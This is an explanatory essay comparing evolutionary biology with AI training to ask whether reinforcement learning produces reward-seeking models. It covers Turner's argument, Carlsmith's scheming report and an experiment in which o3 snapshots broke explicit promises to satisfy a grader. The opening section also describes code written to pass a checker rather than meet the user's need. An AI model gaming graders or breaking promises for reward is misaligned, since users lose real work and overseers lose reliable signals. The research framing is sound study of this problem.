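# Evolution as a Precedent for Reward-Seeking AI: Functions Built from Older Parts and Drives That Never Merged

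## Why evolution is cited on both sides of the argument about reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a disposition that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may acquire in training. A reward-seeking system chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, the number that a training process computes for the system's behaviour and uses to update it. Such a system often behaves like one that cares only about its task, since good work usually earns a good score. The two behave differently when the highest-scoring action is not the one that best does the task. For example, a reward-seeker that knows how an automatic checker works will write a program that satisfies the checker, whether or not the program does what the user wanted.

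Researchers disagree about how readily training on reward produces reward-seeking AI, and people on both sides appeal to biological evolution. Some point out that eyes and enzymes evolved from parts that earlier organisms kept for other reasons, so a training process might also build a capacity that the untrained system lacked. Others point out that natural selection always favoured reproductive success in human ancestors, yet people want things such as sweet food, sex and status, and seldom reproductive success itself.

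### Selection, gradient descent and reward

In natural selection, organisms differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. Fitness is the measure of that success. Biologists usually work with inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's genetic success through its own offspring and its effect on the offspring of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. A gene that leads an animal to feed its sister's young can spread because sisters share many genes. An organism doesn't need to know about fitness or want it for any of this to happen, and the same process applies to oaks, which don't want anything.

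A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that together determine the network's output for a given input. The standard way to train one is gradient descent. It calculates, for every weight at once, which direction of change would lower the error or raise the reward, then moves each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight and only modifies what is already there. But the parallel needs care, because two processes produce an animal. Natural selection acts on the genetic information that produces a brain, as Midler and Vazquez (2026) point out in a neuroscience paper, and the brain then learns within one lifetime.

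In reinforcement learning, an AI (the "agent") acts, receives a reward, and changes so that it will tend to earn more. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A large family of methods, the policy-gradient methods, trains the policy by one rule:

change in weights ∝ average of [ R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the agent took, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action, and R is the reward that followed. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a | s) makes that action more likely in that situation. The reward only sets the size and sign of the step.

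The average runs over actions that the agent took, so training of this kind can reinforce only behaviour that the agent actually produces. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, a single weight sets the probability *p* of the first through the usual logistic curve, and only the first action earns a reward, of 1. The average update is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0. At p = 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and roughly nine out of ten batches of a hundred attempts will not contain the action at all and so will produce no update. However, situations and actions share weights, so strengthening one behaviour may also make a similar, untried one more likely.

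### Turner's 2022 argument

Textbooks on reinforcement learning describe the agent's job as maximising reward, which makes it easy to conclude that a trained agent wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this inference. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will mostly not produce such agents.

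Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain's learning mechanism then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite. These might include the thoughts that the evening would be fun, that the shop was close, and that it was time to take out a wallet. Because none of these thoughts is about reward, the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza but not to pursue reward in general. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same mechanism would strengthen that thought, and over many such evenings the person would come to care more about reward for its own sake. Even then, he adds in a footnote, some of the learning would strengthen ordinary thoughts about shops and food.

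On this view, reward is whatever strengthens the computations that led to it, rather than a description of a goal for the agent to adopt. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". His example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the AI learns, correctly, that the button presses change it. Turner sees no reason for it to then seize the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed.

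Theorems prove that certain learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the agent explores far more than any real agent could. If they applied to people, he says, everyone would eventually seek out a very rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. But people can decline to try the drug, and then they never have the experience they would learn from. As with the policy-gradient rule, learning depends on which actions are sampled, but here the agent partly controls what it samples.

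Turner wrote that the most direct way for an agent to become more of a reward optimiser seems to be that it already makes decisions for the sake of reward, and training extends this to new cases. His original text also made a stronger claim, the must-exist-first objection, which holds that training can reinforce reward-seeking thought only if the AI already has some. It said that agents which do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimisers. He withdrew that wording in November 2022, writing that reward under policy-gradient methods does not in general just reinforce the computations that came before it, and that training could in principle combine a prediction of reward with an action to create a new motive. His remaining claim was a judgement about which path is most likely.

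Turner narrowed the claim again in September 2023, with a note that the essay concerns "model-free" policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from experience. A model-based agent predicts what each action would lead to and picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so if it ranks outcomes by predicted reward, it pursues reward by construction. Turner also said that he had not yet analysed how the starting point changes when developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning begins, a gap that matters more now than it did in 2022. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training, notes that this text includes plenty of information about machine learning. A language model may well start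 reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward that training could reinforce, whereas a network with random weights has none.

### Evolution as a counterexample, and as a precedent

Turner also considers the objection that training on reward selects for agents that get a lot of it, so we should expect agents that aim at it. He answers that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that evolution, which selected for inclusive fitness, produced fitness optimisers. So "we select for X" does not imply "we get something that pursues X". In his example, an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward is then equally selecting for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. The agent could end up pursuing any of these, and selection alone gives no reason to expect reward in particular.

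The argument is logically sound, but a counterexample to a universal rule does not show that the outcome is unlikely in a different process. Turner allowed that reinforcement learning might happen to produce reward optimisers anyway, and said only that the selection argument could not establish it. In the discussion under Turner's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a more specific reason to expect them. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, because real reward signals almost never match the task perfectly. Gradient descent should then favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The example of the red object does not answer this argument, because reward and goal never diverge in that example.

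Evolution was also cited for the opposite view in the same discussion. Wei Dai sketched how an agent that does not seek reward might become one that does. The agent receives its reward as one of its inputs. Curiosity leads it to notice that this number varies with its own behaviour, and its habit of exploring leads it to ask whether it should try to raise the number. It may decide not to, but a slight change to the weights that made "yes" a little more likely would raise expected reward, so training can push the weights that way. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had shaped the essay, replied with almost exactly the must-exist-first objection, that if the agent never tries answering "yes", there is no gradient towards it. Jan Kulveit contributed one sentence to the thread: "Empirically, evolution did something highly similar."

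Kulveit did not elaborate, but an argument can be made for his side. The sampling limit that Pope relied on also applies to natural selection, which can act only on variants that have occurred. Eyes still evolved because, as Darwin argued, simpler forms were useful to the animals that had them. So the limit alone does not show that a capacity must exist before selection can build it. That conclusion also requires that no intermediate form brings any benefit, and whether this is true of reward-seeking depends on the network and its training.

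### Two separate questions

The two appeals to evolution address different questions. The example of the eye bears on whether training can reach reward-seeking by small steps from a network that does not seek reward, while the example of human desire bears on whether reward-seeking, if it appears, will replace the heuristics it grew from. A heuristic here is a learned habit that tends to earn reward in some situations without representing reward, like the rubbish-collecting AI's habit of grabbing what looks like rubbish. Carlsmith thinks the inside of a trained model is likely to be "a tangled kludge" of heuristics, patterns of attention and impulses, and he expects that gradient descent would find it harder to redirect all of these towards a distant new aim than to change one neatly separate goal.

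Someone can consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second. Evolution seems to be such a case, since it built elaborate capacities by small steps but left humans with many separate motives. Turner's overall position is closer to this than the must-exist-first objection suggests. He expected generally intelligent agents to acquire some values concerning reward that would stay secondary. He also wrote that training on a wide range of tasks, from mazes to sonnets, might make those values dominant, because thinking about reward may be reinforced on every task while each specialised habit is reinforced only on its own.

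*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking in a way that leaves room for these partial outcomes. It is the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is stricter than Turner's definition, since his reward optimiser need not represent reward at all, but looser in that it comes in degrees and may hold in some situations but not others. For example, a model might rely on heuristics about pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it writes code.

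Their experiment tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of the same snapshot on two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Then they gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

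The gap grew from 16 points to 78, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can enlarge reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about how reward-seeking starts, because the early snapshot already responded somewhat to its beliefs about the grader, as the must-exist-first objection would require. The heuristics also remained. On a separate set of tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues examined took actions directed at the grader in only 39–42% of transcripts.

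## How natural selection builds complex organs from parts with other uses

In 1871, the English biologist St George Mivart raised a version of the must-exist-first objection against natural selection, which he had at first accepted and later turned against. He argued that selection can improve an organ once it is useful but cannot explain how the organ began. St John's College, Cambridge, in *'On the Genesis of Species', by St George Jackson Mivart (1871)*, calls this one of the few concrete objections to Darwin's theory.

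The Spectator, reviewing Mivart's book in May 1871, used the giraffe to explain the difficulty. A long neck lets the animal eat leaves when drought has burnt up the grass, but it isn't obvious what the giraffe's ancestors gained from a neck only a fraction longer than usual. Mivart thought insects resembling leaves or twigs were a harder case. He argued that if small variations go in all directions, they should cancel out long before any insect looks enough like a leaf to fool a bird.

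### Darwin's replies

Darwin answered these cases in the 1872 edition of *Origin of Species*. He argued that in a severe drought, an animal that could reach even an inch or two higher than the others would often be the one that survived. Variations in the insects would cancel out only if nothing selected among them. If an insect already happened to look slightly like a leaf, birds would tend to miss the variants that looked more like one and eat those that looked less like one.

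Darwin's most detailed reply to Mivart concerned whales. The Greenland whale strains its food from sea water through baleen, about 300 horny plates on each side of the mouth, the longest of them ten to fifteen feet. Mivart granted that selection would enlarge baleen that was already big enough to be useful, and asked how it got that far. Darwin pointed to ducks and geese. The shoveller duck sifts mud with a comb of 188 thin plates along each side of its upper beak. The common duck has about fifty coarser plates and sifts less well, while the common goose has about 27 and only crops grass. Each of these birds can feed itself with the beak it has, so small changes could turn a grazing beak into a sifting one with no useless stage in between. Darwin added that he was not claiming that whales had ancestors with beaks like ducks. Living species can show that an intermediate form would have worked,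 but not that the whale's ancestors had it.

Darwin had already treated the eye in the same way. Some simple animals have only a nerve surrounded by pigment and covered by clear skin, which lets them tell light from dark. In certain starfish, the pigment lines a small pit filled with jelly, which concentrates the light without forming an image. Darwin set aside the question of how a nerve first became sensitive to light, which he said concerned him hardly more than the origin of life.

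These replies assume that an organ keeps the same job throughout its history and only gets better at it. Darwin also argued that organs can change jobs. Some fish breathe with gills and also take in air through a swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that keeps them afloat. When two organs share a task, one can change a good deal while the other keeps the animal alive. Darwin concluded that the swim bladder had become the lung. Biologists now think the swim bladder evolved from an early lung, but his general point doesn't depend on the direction.

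Darwin found an example in barnacles where more of the history is still visible. Stalked barnacles have two tiny folds of skin that hold their eggs in place and, Darwin thought, help very slightly with breathing. In barnacles without stalks, the same folds are large, hold no eggs and work as gills. Darwin remarked that if the stalked barnacles had died out, nobody would have guessed that the gills began as egg-holders. So if we can't think of a use for an early stage of an organ, that is only weak evidence that it had none.

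### Exaptation and duplicated genes

Darwin had no special word for a feature that had changed its use. In *Exaptation* (1982), the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a feature that now improves an organism's fitness but that natural selection did not build for its current role. They kept "adaptation" for features that selection built for their current role.

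An exaptation can come from a feature that selection built for something else, or from one that selection did not build at all. Darwin described a case of the second kind. A young mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, have unfused skulls too, so the gaps probably arose from the way skulls grow.

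Gould and Vrba used feathers to illustrate how adaptation and exaptation can alternate, without vouching for the scenario they described. In that scenario, feathers first evolved because they kept an animal warm. They then turned out to be useful for catching insects, and selection enlarged the ones on the arms for that purpose. Large arm feathers made flight possible, and selection reshaped the skeleton and nervous system for flying. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle whether feathers came before flight. Since the 1990s, palaeontologists have described feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, which supports the idea that feathers came first, but the fossils don't establish that insect-catching was the middle stage.

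Proteins can also take on new uses, and gene duplication makes this easier. When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes copies a stretch twice, so its descendants carry two copies of a gene. One copy can keep making the original protein while mutations change the other. As in Darwin's argument about gills and swim bladders, the organism can keep the old function while the new one develops.

Lysozyme, an enzyme found in tears, mucus and egg white, kills bacteria by breaking down their cell walls. Gould and Vrba describe how an altered copy of the lysozyme gene came to make a milk protein called α-lactalbumin, which is not an enzyme. It attaches to another protein, which already joined sugars together in the liver and other organs, and changes which sugars that protein joins, so that the two together make lactose, the sugar in milk. Evolution thus produced a new function from two old proteins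 by altering a spare copy of one and leaving the other largely unchanged.

### A calculation of the steps to an eye

Darwin showed that simple eyes are useful, but not how many small improvements separate a simple eye from a complex one. Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated this number in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer above it and a dark pigment layer below, and looked for a series of small changes that each increased the spatial detail the eye could detect.

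The route starts with the patch sinking into a cup. Pigment at the sides blocks light from some directions, so each cell receives light from a narrower part of the scene. Next, the opening of the cup narrows, as in a pinhole camera. A smaller opening lets in less light, so narrowing it eventually stops helping. After that, vision improves more if the transparent material in the opening becomes denser with protein, which bends the light and gradually forms a lens.

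Nilsson and Pelger broke this route into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and counted 1,829 of them. They then estimated how fast selection could make such changes, using a standard formula for the response to selection:

change per generation = h² × i × V = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

Here h² is the share of the variation between individuals that offspring inherit, i is the strength of selection, and V is the amount of variation relative to the average. Deliberately low values for selection and variation give a change of 0.005% per generation. Making 1,829 successive changes of 1% multiplies the starting value by about 80 million (1.01 to the power 1,829). At 0.005% per generation, it takes about 364,000 generations to reach the same total, or a few hundred thousand years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

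Nilsson and Pelger's work on eye evolution was a calculation, although writers often describe it as a computer simulation, as the review article *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out. They assumed that useful variation was always available and calculated what selection would do with it, without simulating mutation or reproduction. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, which presents a tool for varying the model's assumptions, reports that preliminary analyses support the estimate, but notes that it may be limited by covering only the eye's geometry. The calculation is therefore good evidence that a continuous path of improvements exists between a light-sensitive patch and a camera eye. It doesn't explain where the light-sensitive cells came from, or how the nervous system kept up with what the eye could detect.

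### Citrate-eating bacteria

Biologists watched a new function appear in an experiment with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply for between six and seven generations until the glucose runs out. The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can normally use citrate only when there is no oxygen, and Lenski's flasks contain air. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes samples of the bacteria, which can be thawed and grown again.

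Around generation 31,000, a few cells in one population began to grow on citrate in air. According to *The Birth of the New, the Rewiring of the Old*, by the science journalist Carl Zimmer, they grew very slowly at first and took a couple of thousand generations to grow well enough to turn the flask cloudy. By generation 33,000 they dominated, and the population had grown several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after thirty years.

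Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the long delay. One was that the ability required an extremely rare mutation, so this population had been lucky. The other was that it required an ordinary mutation that could occur, or have an effect, only in bacteria that already carried certain other mutations. Restarting evolution from the frozen samples could distinguish between them, because early and late samples should be equally likely to produce citrate users under the first explanation, while late samples should produce them more often under the second.

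Blount's dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, and none among a further 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to produce them, so Blount and his colleagues concluded that some enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

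Biologists divide the full history into three phases. The first is potentiation, the build-up of the genetic background that made the new ability possible. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced genomes from the population and found that at least three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. All three could evolve the ability, but some more readily than others, so Blount and colleagues inferred that several mutations had contributed.

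Actualisation, the first appearance of the ability, came from a copying error. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. The error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of the gene next to a promoter (a sequence that switches on the gene after it) that is active when oxygen is present. The transporter itself did not have to change. Blount and colleagues call the event an exaptation.

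In the refinement phase, further mutations improved the new ability. The earliest citrate users lost succinate, another useful molecule, whenever they took in citrate, because the transporter exchanges one for the other. A later mutation increased the activity of a different transporter that brings succinate back.

The experiment fits the must-exist-first objection in one respect, because selection could not favor citrate use during the 31,000 generations when no cell could use citrate in air. But selection for other traits can produce changes that a later function benefits from, and it did so here. Blount and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, report that the benefit of using citrate depended partly on an earlier improvement in using acetate, a waste product that *E. coli* releases as it consumes glucose.

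Researchers dispute how unusual this history was. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, object to treating it as a prime example of contingency, meaning the dependence of later evolution on earlier accidents. With a colleague, they had previously selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained citrate users within about a hundred generations. Their result suggests that Lenski's daily transfers made the first steps unusually hard, since a cell that grows very slowly on citrate gains little before the next transfer. It doesn't undermine the replays, which compared early and late samples under matched conditions. Outcomes that depend on earlier mutations can also be repeatable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) found that separate populations left for long periods without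 fresh food repeatedly acquired the same adaptations, even though many of those adaptations depended on earlier ones.

### A receptor older than its hormone

Some functions need two parts that are useless without each other, which seems to make gradual evolution harder. For example, the hormone aldosterone regulates the body's salt balance by attaching to a protein called the mineralocorticoid receptor, which then switches genes on. Aldosterone has no effect without this receptor, and the receptor seems pointless without a hormone to respond to.

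In 2006, Jamie Bridgham, Sean Carroll and Joseph Thornton investigated how this pair came about. The mineralocorticoid receptor and its close relative, the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the stress hormone cortisol, descend from one ancestral gene that was duplicated early in vertebrate history. Bridgham's team reconstructed the ancestral protein. *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function*, a later paper on the same receptors, describes the method. Researchers line up the protein sequences of living species, infer their family tree, and calculate which ancestral sequence would most probably have given rise to them all. They then make a gene with that sequence, put it in living cells, and test the protein the cells produce.

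The reconstructed receptor responded to aldosterone, although the distribution of aldosterone among living animals suggests that the hormone arose much later, in the line that led to land vertebrates. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split off very early, are not known to make aldosterone, but their receptor also responds to it, as *Novel Evolution of Mineralocorticoid Receptor in Humans* (2024) notes. This is probably because the ancestral receptor already worked with older hormones of similar shape, and aldosterone happened to fit the same pocket. Bridgham and her colleagues called this pairing of a new hormone with an existing receptor "molecular exploitation".

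Such reconstructions are generally less reliable for older proteins. In *Evolution of Minimal Specificity and Promiscuity in Steroid Hormone Receptors*, researchers reconstructed two even older members of the family. The average probability that they had inferred each position correctly was 93% for the younger protein and 70% for the older one. At the positions that touch the hormone, the average was at least 90% for both.

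The dates are less certain. Published estimates for the ancestor of the aldosterone and cortisol receptors range from about 470 million years, in *Collective Dynamics Differentiates Functional Divergence in Protein Evolution*, to 550 million years, in the 2024 paper. The receptor also does not always come first. *An amphioxus orthologue of the estrogen receptor that does not bind estradiol* reports that amphioxus, a small fish-like relative of the vertebrates, has a version of the oestrogen receptor that does not bind the main oestrogen. The paper suggests that the hormone, if it is as ancient as it seems, first worked through some other receptor. Either the hormone or the receptor can therefore have a use before the other exists.

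### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe revived Mivart's objection in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996). He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is removed. A mousetrap is an example, because it catches no mice without its spring. Behe argued that blood clotting and the flagellum, the rotating tail with which many bacteria swim, are also irreducibly complex. He argued that natural selection can't assemble such a system by improving it one part at a time, because a version with a part missing would do nothing that selection could favour. He concluded that an intelligent designer was responsible.

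The main reply is that a part can be essential now even if it wasn't when it was added. Suppose part A does a job poorly by itself, and part B then appears and helps. A can then change in ways that rely on B, and after enough such changes neither works alone. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1918. Lungs went through something like it. Fish with gills could manage without lungs, but land animals have lost their gills and die if their lungs fail. Removing a part from the finished system can show what the system needs today, but it reveals little about the order in which the parts arrived.

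Behe accepted that indirect routes were possible in principle, but thought them too improbable for systems with many parts. When the receptor study appeared, he replied that one protein and one hormone were too simple to count as irreducibly complex. That is a fair point about scale, since the study doesn't show how a flagellum evolved, but it does show an indirect route of the kind he considered improbable. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, a review of evolutionary convergence, also makes the flagellum seem less unlikely. It lists the flagellar motor among the structures that evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms.

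### What the objection gets right

Selection does need something to start from. Darwin conceded this when discussing insects that look like leaves. He wrote that large animals hardly ever imitate particular objects, and usually match only the colours of their surroundings, because some rough resemblance is necessary at the outset. A leaf-sized insect can look a little like a leaf by accident, but a deer can't. Similarly, if *E. coli* had possessed no citrate transporter, moving a promoter would not have given it one. The objection is therefore sound if it means that selection needs raw materials, but not if it means that the finished capacity, or a small version of it, must exist beforehand.

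The organism must also survive each step, which can rule out some routes between two working forms. Two changes to the ancestral receptor account for much of the cortisol receptor's loss of sensitivity to aldosterone, but the receptor keeps working throughout only if they happen in one order. When Bridgham and her colleagues made one of the changes alone, the receptor hardly responded to any hormone. When they made the other change first, it still responded to one of the older hormones, and adding the remaining change then produced a receptor that responded to cortisol. The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the protein. *Collective Dynamics* recounts that when researchers swapped the same two positions between the modern human receptors, the resulting proteins bound no hormone at all, because the rest of each protein had changed in the meantime.

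Darwin expected many potentially useful transitions never to happen. Oceanic islands have seals but no land mammals descended from them, and he thought this was because a seal beginning to hunt on such an island would find no prey there. He wrote that gradual change with a benefit at every stage happens "only under certain peculiar conditions". Requiring a benefit at every stage may be slightly too strict, since a harmless mutation can spread by chance without bringing any benefit. How often a complex function can evolve without beneficial steps is hard to measure in animals, but Lenski and other colleagues had already tested it in 2003 with self-copying computer programs.

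## An experiment that tested whether the intermediate steps must pay

The experiment ran in Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started with a program that had no trace of a certain complex function and recorded every mutation on the way to it. They also removed the benefit of the early stages and checked whether the complex function still evolved, a test biologists can rarely run on living things.

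### How a program gains processing time

Each program was a ring of instructions of 26 possible kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 made it copy itself and 35 did nothing. Whenever a program copied itself, each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and the copy occasionally gained or lost an instruction. This gave the ancestor an average of 0.225 mutations per copy. Each population held 3,600 programs, and each new copy replaced a neighbouring program or its own parent, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common. The runs lasted for about 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's copying speed.

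A program could run faster by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The function AND, for example, takes two strings and gives a 1 wherever both have a 1. The first time a program produced the correct output for a function, Avida multiplied the program's processing speed by a fixed factor, from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for the hardest. An output with even one wrong digit did not increase the speed, and neither did repeating a function.

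The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which gives a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The instruction set contained only one logical operation, nand ("not and"), which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else, so programs had to build every other function out of nand operations. EQU takes at least five of them, more than any of the other functions. The reward factor for each function was 2 to the power of this minimum number, so it was 2⁵ = 32 for EQU.

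The table below works through one way of computing EQU in five operations, for the short inputs A = 0011 and B = 0101.

| Step | Operation | Result | Function | Reward factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 1110 | NAND | 2 |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N ("not A, or B") | 4 |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N ("A, or not B") | same function as step 2 |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR ("A and B differ") | 16 |
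| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

Every intermediate result here is the correct output of a simpler function that also earned a reward. A program that computes XOR therefore needs only one more nand operation to compute EQU, but it must also read the inputs, store the intermediate results and output the right one. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. Even the easiest function was more than one mutation away from the ancestor.

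### What happened when the simpler functions earned nothing

When all nine functions earned rewards, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46%). Lenski and colleagues then withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, running ten populations under each of the 36 possible arrangements. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and in at least one population under every arrangement. Chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two rates (p ≈ 0.08).

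Finally, they rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none of 50 populations. These populations tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all functions earned rewards, because their programs tended to be shorter and to copy themselves faster. Either number is a tiny fraction of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so a population was very unlikely to find EQU without something to guide its search.

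Zero successes in 50 does not prove that EQU cannot evolve without rewarded intermediates. If the true success rate were 6%, about one such experiment in twenty would still produce no successes. But even 6% would be far below 46%. The drop probably happens because mutations sometimes produce part of the machinery for EQU, but if that part brings no benefit, selection doesn't preserve it and later mutations break it.

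### The route that one population took

Avida records every program's ancestry, so the researchers could trace the line of descent to EQU. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at step 111, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Thirteen of the beneficial steps gave a program a function that its parent lacked, and in six of those the program lost a simpler function as it gained a harder one.

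The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced each one in turn with an instruction that does nothing, and in 35 of the 60 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. EQU was thus irreducibly complex in Behe's sense, yet it arose through a single mutation in a parent that could not perform it. Eight of the 35 instructions came from the ancestor. The other 27 had evolved, 26 of them before any program in the lineage performed EQU. Most of the 35 had already been useful, since 22 were also necessary for simpler functions.

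At step 110, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting set of instructions, but one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU. To check whether the harmful mutation contributed to EQU or just happened to be present when the useful mutation arose, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first program that performed EQU. The program lost EQU, so EQU depended on the harmful mutation, at least in that program.

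### Why no single intermediate was essential

The 23 successful populations reached EQU by very different routes. Sixteen mutations would have been enough in principle, but the lineages took between 51 and 721 steps. EQU depended on anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by one mutation in 19 populations and by two in the other four.

Those parents performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. But each of the eight functions was missing from at least one of the 23 parents. A population evidently needed some rewarded intermediates to evolve EQU, but no particular one.

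The overlap between functions probably explains this. Many functions need instructions that read two inputs, store an intermediate result and output the answer. If XOR is no longer rewarded, selection for NOR or AND may still preserve much of the same machinery, and a later mutation can adapt it to perform EQU. Withholding one or two rewards therefore had little effect, but when all eight were withheld, selection no longer preserved the parts.

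The reward for EQU itself also mattered. Without it, 20 of the 23 mutations that produced EQU would have lowered fitness, usually because they damaged other functions, and selection would have tended to eliminate most of the first programs that could perform EQU.

### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU was harmful when it arose. Reversing it removed EQU in three of the five. A route to a complex function can therefore include a harmful step, but three cases provide little evidence about how much such steps matter.

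Covert's 2010 doctoral dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, tested this by banning harmful mutations. The software checked each new program before it entered the population. If a mutation had lowered fitness, the software either undid it or replaced it with another mutation. Covert tried five versions of the ban, each on 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, for about 45,000 generations. Under all five, populations ended up significantly less fit than populations with ordinary mutations.

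At least one population under each version reached the highest fitness of any unrestricted population. So routes without harmful steps existed, but populations were slower to find them.

Covert next looked for the mutations responsible. The successful lineages of the 50 unrestricted populations contained 22,263 mutations, of which 1,746 were harmful when they arose. Only 36 of these reduced fitness by more than 1%, later became beneficial in combination with another mutation, and survived to the end. For each of the 36, Covert started 20 new populations from the program that carried the harmful mutation and 20 from its parent, and allowed no further harmful mutations in either group. The populations that began with the harmful mutation ended up significantly fitter in 11 cases, and there was no significant difference in the other 25.

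In one of the 36 cases, a mutation undid an earlier improvement in copying speed and reduced fitness by 9%. Another mutation soon afterwards produced EQU and raised fitness eightfold. Without the harmful mutation, it would have reduced fitness by 99%. All 20 populations that started with the harmful mutation evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started from its parent did. When Covert allowed harmful mutations again, 13 of 20 populations starting from the parent evolved EQU, and all 13 passed through a harmful mutation. Nine took the original route of two essential mutations, with its 9% drop in fitness, while three took a route of three mutations with a drop of only 5%. The numbers are small, but they fit Covert's suggestion that the number of mutations a route needs matters more than how far fitness falls along the way.

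But a harmful step on a successful lineage isn't always necessary. In another case, two mutations together produced EQU. If one came first it was harmful, and if the other came first it made no difference. Covert ran 50 new populations from the starting program, and 49 evolved EQU. Of those, 19 took the harmful order, 21 took the harmless one, and nine evolved EQU through other mutations.

Covert, Lenski and colleagues published the work in a journal, with further tests, as *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013). According to the abstract stored with their data, the long-term benefit of harmful mutations shrank or vanished when the mutation rate was much higher or much lower, but remained when programs could exchange genetic material, as sexual organisms do. In a blog post about the paper, Covert emphasised that the crucial mutations were rare, with only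 11 across 50 populations, and wrote that evolution stalls without them, possibly for very long periods.

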